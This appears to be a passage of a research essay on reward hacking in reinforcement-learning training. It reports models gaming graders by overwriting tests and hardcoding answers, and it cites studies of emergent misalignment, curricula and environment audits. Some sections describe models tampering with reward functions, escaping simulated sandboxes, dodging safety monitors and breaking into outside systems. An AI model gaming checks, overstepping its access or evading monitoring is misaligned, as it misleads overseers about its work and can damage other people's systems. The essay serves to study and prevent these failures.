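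The cheating carried over to the HumanEval programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4% to 41%. In Qwen3-8B the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency that was barely visible after fine-tuning. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

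Blocking the original exploit would not have stopped the cheating on HumanEval, where the models wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of overwriting the test. Reducing the reward for cheating during reinforcement learning lowered the share of cheating solutions on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% with the largest reduction. That was still well above the original 3%, so the correction carried over only in part, as with Denison and colleagues' retraining.

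### How far the habit spreads

Other experiments support some of the links in the sequence from sycophancy to tampering. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit one kind of grader and tested it on others. Training on sycophancy raised the model's rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%, and training on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

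How readily cheating spreads to new kinds of exploit depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen 3 32B were about equally able to cheat, each finding about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in less than 5%.

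*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also found that exploits carry over only in limited ways. In several cases, exploits a model learned through reinforcement learning lasted longer than those it copied from another model's examples. Removing bad examples before fine-tuning may therefore be easier than undoing what a model has learned from a flawed grader.

Some tasks also spread cheating more than others. Deng and colleagues used SimHack, a simulator fitted to records of real training runs, to estimate how rewarding an exploit on one programming problem affects behavior on the rest. For the problem with the strongest estimated effect, a typical exploit returned fixed answers for three inputs and zero for everything else. At first, such programs were much rarer than programs that passed the example tests but were simply wrong, but they came to dominate training. A developer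 who looked only for the most common failures early in training could miss the one that later spreads.

### The cost of an early flaw

A flaw in an early task may do more harm than the same flaw in a late one, because the model then enters every later level cheating more often. This is an inference, since none of these experiments moved a flaw from the start of a curriculum to the end.

In Rad and colleagues' model of how exploits spread, if an exploit's normalized lead stays constant, one that starts in 1% of attempts reaches half of them about nine times sooner than one that starts in 0.1%. Real training seems less sensitive to the starting rate. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a hidden word that was five times as common as another at the start became established less than twice as fast.

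Replacement exploits gain little on tasks that the model usually solves, but early tasks aren't always like this. Denison and colleagues' first tasks were easy to cheat on but offered little or no reward for honesty, and o4-mini cheated on puzzles it couldn't solve. The most damaging flaws are therefore probably in early tasks where honest attempts often fail and cheating is easy. A curriculum that keeps such tasks in the training set, as AdaCuRL does, could go on rewarding the exploit long after the model has moved to harder levels.

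Developers can delay cheating by reordering tasks, without repairing them. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four orders for the same set of programming problems, then tested them in real training runs. Cheating became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, which included easiest first and a random order. But every problem still had the loophole, so a better order mainly allowed more honest training before cheating became dominant. The simulator also needs records of earlier runs with the cheating labeled, so it helps only against exploits the developer can detect.

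It probably makes sense for developers to audit the early tasks most heavily for exploits they don't yet know about. If they find a flaw before training begins, they only have to repair the task, but after several promotions they also have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy, and retraining may leave some of the cheating in place.

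## Finding and removing faulty environments

Current AI agents differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives rates for more of the 20 models tested:

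| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model might cheat about as rarely as GPT-6.2 Sol or about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than exploiting a grader. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

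The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more.

Training can reinforce an exploit even if the model rarely attempts it. Whether the exploit then spreads depends on the grader, and premise 5 assumes that enough graders score the attempts correctly.

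### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the most detailed public account of faulty environments in a company's own training. Anthropic published it on August 31, after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

In February, Anthropic noticed two odd habits while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also repeatedly earned a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Both habits look like bonus exploits, since the model could add them to honest work. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a checkpoint from before the habits appeared.

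Going back to an earlier copy of the model avoids a weakness of retraining, which left some cheating in place in Denison and colleagues' experiment. But the longer the developer takes to notice the exploit, the more training it has to redo. Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training.

By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flag, and new faults appeared faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide what it is doing.

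In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and set a common specification for environments and rewards. They flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Repaired environments had to be certified again before entering another training run.

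The 10% includes other kinds of fault and leaves out whatever the monitors missed, so it is not an estimate of how many environments a model could exploit. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer than necessary.

Those dismissals can leave more faulty environments in training than the monitor's misses do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypothetical environments are faulty, and that a monitor flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers then get 180 flags, half of them false. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, 18 faulty environments stay in training, along with the ten that the monitor missed. More precise flags would help reviewers and are possible in some settings. When Thaman checked 50 runs that an automated classifier had flagged as exploits, 47 of the flags were correct.

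The number of faults a review finds also depends on how thorough the search is. Rajan had a model search for patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks while behaving differently from the reference fix. It succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and a stronger attacker raised the figure to 57.8%. An environment that passed a check against a weak attacker may therefore be exploitable once the model in training becomes stronger. Some graders do resist deliberate attacks, since agents that were trying to cheat passed none of 61 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science.

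### Promoting and demoting environments

Like a curriculum, Anthropic's environment review uses the model's results to make decisions about training. A curriculum takes the environments as given and decides which ones the model should train on, while the review decides whether an environment should be used in training at all. A flagged environment is removed and can return once it has been repaired and certified.

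A curriculum and a reviewer can respond differently to the same results. If a model's pass rate on a task jumps from 10% to 90%, a curriculum moves the model to harder tasks, but a reviewer would first look for a loophole. If every attempt fails, a curriculum moves the model to easier tasks or waits, while a reviewer would check whether the task can be solved at all. A developer who only adjusts the difficulty makes neither check.

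Some developers now run such checks as they create tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, describes having a coding agent attempt each new programming task four times. If a solution passes the tests but is found incorrect on review, the tests may be incomplete, and the task needs to be re-examined. The developers also run adversarial tests and audit attempts both before and during training.

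Checks during training matter because a model may find flaws in an environment that seemed clean at the start. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how developers removed several sources of leaked answers from software tasks and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. They found this insufficient because improving models can discover shortcuts that people struggle to anticipate, so they added a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects a risky pattern of behavior during training.

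Blocking one way to hack the reward can also lead a model to look for another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects examples of this. In one, the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, and agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

### Training a model on 80 faulty environments

To see what its checks might be preventing, Anthropic trained a model comparable to its Claude Opus models on 80 real environments with known faults. Monitors had caught a model cheating in some of these environments during actual training runs, and reviewers had found a way to cheat in the others. The model learned to cheat often.

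The researchers then placed the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on recent security incidents. Another language model produced the results of every action, so nothing the model did affected a real system. The cheating carried over to much more serious behavior. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems to get a high score. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave dangerous advice when a grader rewarded such advice, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less.

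The model still appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not bring a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. Ordinary alignment tests therefore did little to reveal the problem. A developer who retests a model for the effects of faulty environments should include tasks with a visible score, because the model may behave well on all others.

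All 80 environments had known faults, whereas Anthropic's review flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix. The experiment therefore shows the effect of concentrated exposure to faulty environments, and a smaller share might have a much weaker effect. The comparison with the starting model also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the faults, since the trained model had received more reinforcement learning overall. Training another copy for as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be a cleaner test.

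Anthropic suspects that imperfect environments contributed to its real incidents, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for one failure in those incidents, a tendency to explain away signs that a system was real. The behavior appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

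### Earlier results and open replications

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a similar spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told models about several exploits, either in the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents, then trained them in real coding environments where the exploits worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because nobody trains the models directly on the wider misbehavior.

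Outsiders couldn't check this result with Anthropic's models and environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models knew about the exploits only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

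The wider misalignment was much less consistent than the cheating. The models that learned to cheat from documents misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Most of the increase came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65%. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison copies the same way but with the exploits disabled. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was clearly worse than its comparison copy. The difference was less certain for the smaller model, because its comparison copy had also drifted toward misalignment.

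As premise 1 predicts, they also got more consistent cheating after switching to harder programming problems, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. They found that a penalty for drifting away from the reference model led some models to cheat while writing reasoning about solving the problem honestly. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed the cheating.

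*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a more successful replication, based on four or five training runs per setting. Cheating increased misalignment when the prompt described the exploits, while training in environments without the loopholes reduced it. *Inoculation prompting* also reduced misalignment. In this method, the training prompt tells the model that exploits are acceptable, so that using them doesn't teach it to disobey. Teaching the model a similar belief through synthetic documents didn't reduce misalignment, even though tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief.

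Another open experiment found almost no emergent misalignment. Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of exploitable coding environments, without telling them about the exploits. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated in some unfamiliar environments, but they scored close to zero on the same kinds of misalignment test. A curriculum helps a model learn whatever the graders reward. These graders rewarded cheating, so the researchers could use a curriculum to help the models discover exploits, changing the mix of environments as the models mastered some of them.

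How far cheating spreads therefore seems to depend on the model, on how it learns about the exploits, and perhaps on how varied they are. It's much clearer that training on faulty environments teaches models to cheat. Giving a model better values beforehand may not prevent this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-20b to follow rules or hold certain values, then trained them on exploitable environments. The earlier training did not prevent reward hacking.

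### Tasks that can't be solved honestly

Anthropic says that misaligned behavior comes disproportionately from environments that are vulnerable to cheating and environments that are impossible to solve without it. AISI created one of the impossible kind when it misconfigured a cybersecurity task. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

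A curriculum usually measures difficulty by how often the model fails, and by that measure an impossible task is simply a very hard one. Consider the rule that drops a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Solvable tasks leave the collection as the model masters them, but impossible ones stay. If 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, their share grows like this:

| Share of solvable tasks mastered and dropped | Tasks left | Share of remaining tasks that are impossible |
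|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 99% | about 60 | 84% |

While every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from these tasks under GRPO, and they mostly waste computing time. Once the model finds an exploit, the tasks strongly reward cheating and never reward honest work. When the exploit succeeds in 70% of attempts, the rule drops the tasks as mastered, and the developer's records make it look as if the model has finally learned the hardest material.

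Filtering out tasks that the model never solves is only a partial remedy. AdaCuRL removes problems that the untrained model almost always fails. This would exclude many impossible tasks, but also hard tasks that are worth learning later. If the untrained model occasionally cheats on an impossible task, that task could pass the filter, enter the hardest bucket and stay in training to the end.

A solvability check uses evidence other than the model's results to determine whether a task can be solved. The simplest version runs a known solution in the environment and confirms that the grader accepts it. This catches broken tests, missing files and offline services. It doesn't catch a prompt that leaves out necessary information, because whoever wrote the known solution had that information. One SWE-bench Verified problem, for example, leaves out a necessary function name. To catch these omissions,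 someone has to attempt the task with only the information and tools that the model gets.

Failed attempts alone are weak evidence that a task is impossible. A model with an honest success rate of 30% fails four times in a row about 24% of the time, and one with a 10% rate does so about 66% of the time. Anthropic now advises its evaluation partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable in principle before they run it, and the same advice makes sense for training. A task that passes this check can still break after a later software update.

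With this check, a curriculum could distinguish between two kinds of tasks on which the model always scores zero. If a task has a working solution that the model never finds, the model needs easier versions or demonstrations. If nobody can produce a working solution, the task should be removed from training until someone repairs it.

A few impossible tasks are still useful as tests, as long as their scores don't affect the reward. An honest attempt can't pass, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats successfully, without anyone judging its attempts. ImpossibleBench works this way. Anthropic has added a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. In a simulation of this kind, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates probably overstate cheating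 on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed.

Models also need an acceptable way to give up. In one of Anthropic's real incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Cheating would be less attractive if the environment let the model report a broken task and scored that report at least as high as a successful exploit.

### Repair or curriculum design

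A team with limited time has to choose between repairing environments and designing a better curriculum. For replacement exploits, the arithmetic favors repair when the flaw is known. A curriculum can only shrink an exploit's lead of 1 − p by raising the honest success rate p. If the team repairs the grader, the exploit earns nothing, so its lead becomes −p and training discourages it.

The experimental evidence supports the same conclusion, although no study has directly compared easier problems with repaired environments for the same effort. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, models trained on easier problems still cheated in six of ten runs. When Thaman made test environments harder to exploit, such as by removing a folder that contained the answers, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, with no loss of successful work. Thaman tested models that had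 already finished training, so they had no chance to learn ways around the repairs. Anthropic credits its cleanup with preventing worse behavior, but it changed many things at once and has no matched run without the cleanup.

Repairing only some of the faulty environments can still help. Suppose a model can't tell which graders have a flaw and tries the same exploit on every task. If a share f of the tasks have the flaw, cheating earns an average reward of f, so it does worse than honest work whenever f is below p, the average reward for honest work. This is the case when f is 10% and p is 30%. A model that can recognize the faulty tasks avoids this lower reward by cheating only on those, and capable agents can often inspect an environment before deciding what to do. Partial repair therefore helps most while models are still bad at recognizing faulty tasks.

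Unlike repair, curriculum design doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. Raising p weakens every replacement exploit, including those that no monitor has detected, and a single rule can cover thousands of environments. Repair takes separate work on each environment, and Anthropic's experience suggests that human judgment is the bottleneck. Curriculum records can also point reviewers to tasks whose pass rate jumped suddenly or never moved. Rajan found that models pass exploitable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty, mostly because some of the other tasks were nearly impossible to pass. An unusually high pass rate is therefore a reason to inspect a task, but it doesn't prove that the task is faulty.

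It makes sense to run known solutions and remove the tasks where they fail before designing a curriculum, because the curriculum will rely on the graders' scores whether or not they are correct. This check takes comparatively little effort and would improve almost any curriculum.

A repaired grader, in turn, works better with a suitable curriculum. Training discourages a failed attempt at the old exploit only if other attempts in the group succeed. If the task is so hard that every attempt fails, the model remains inclined to try the exploit and can use it in the next environment that still has the flaw.
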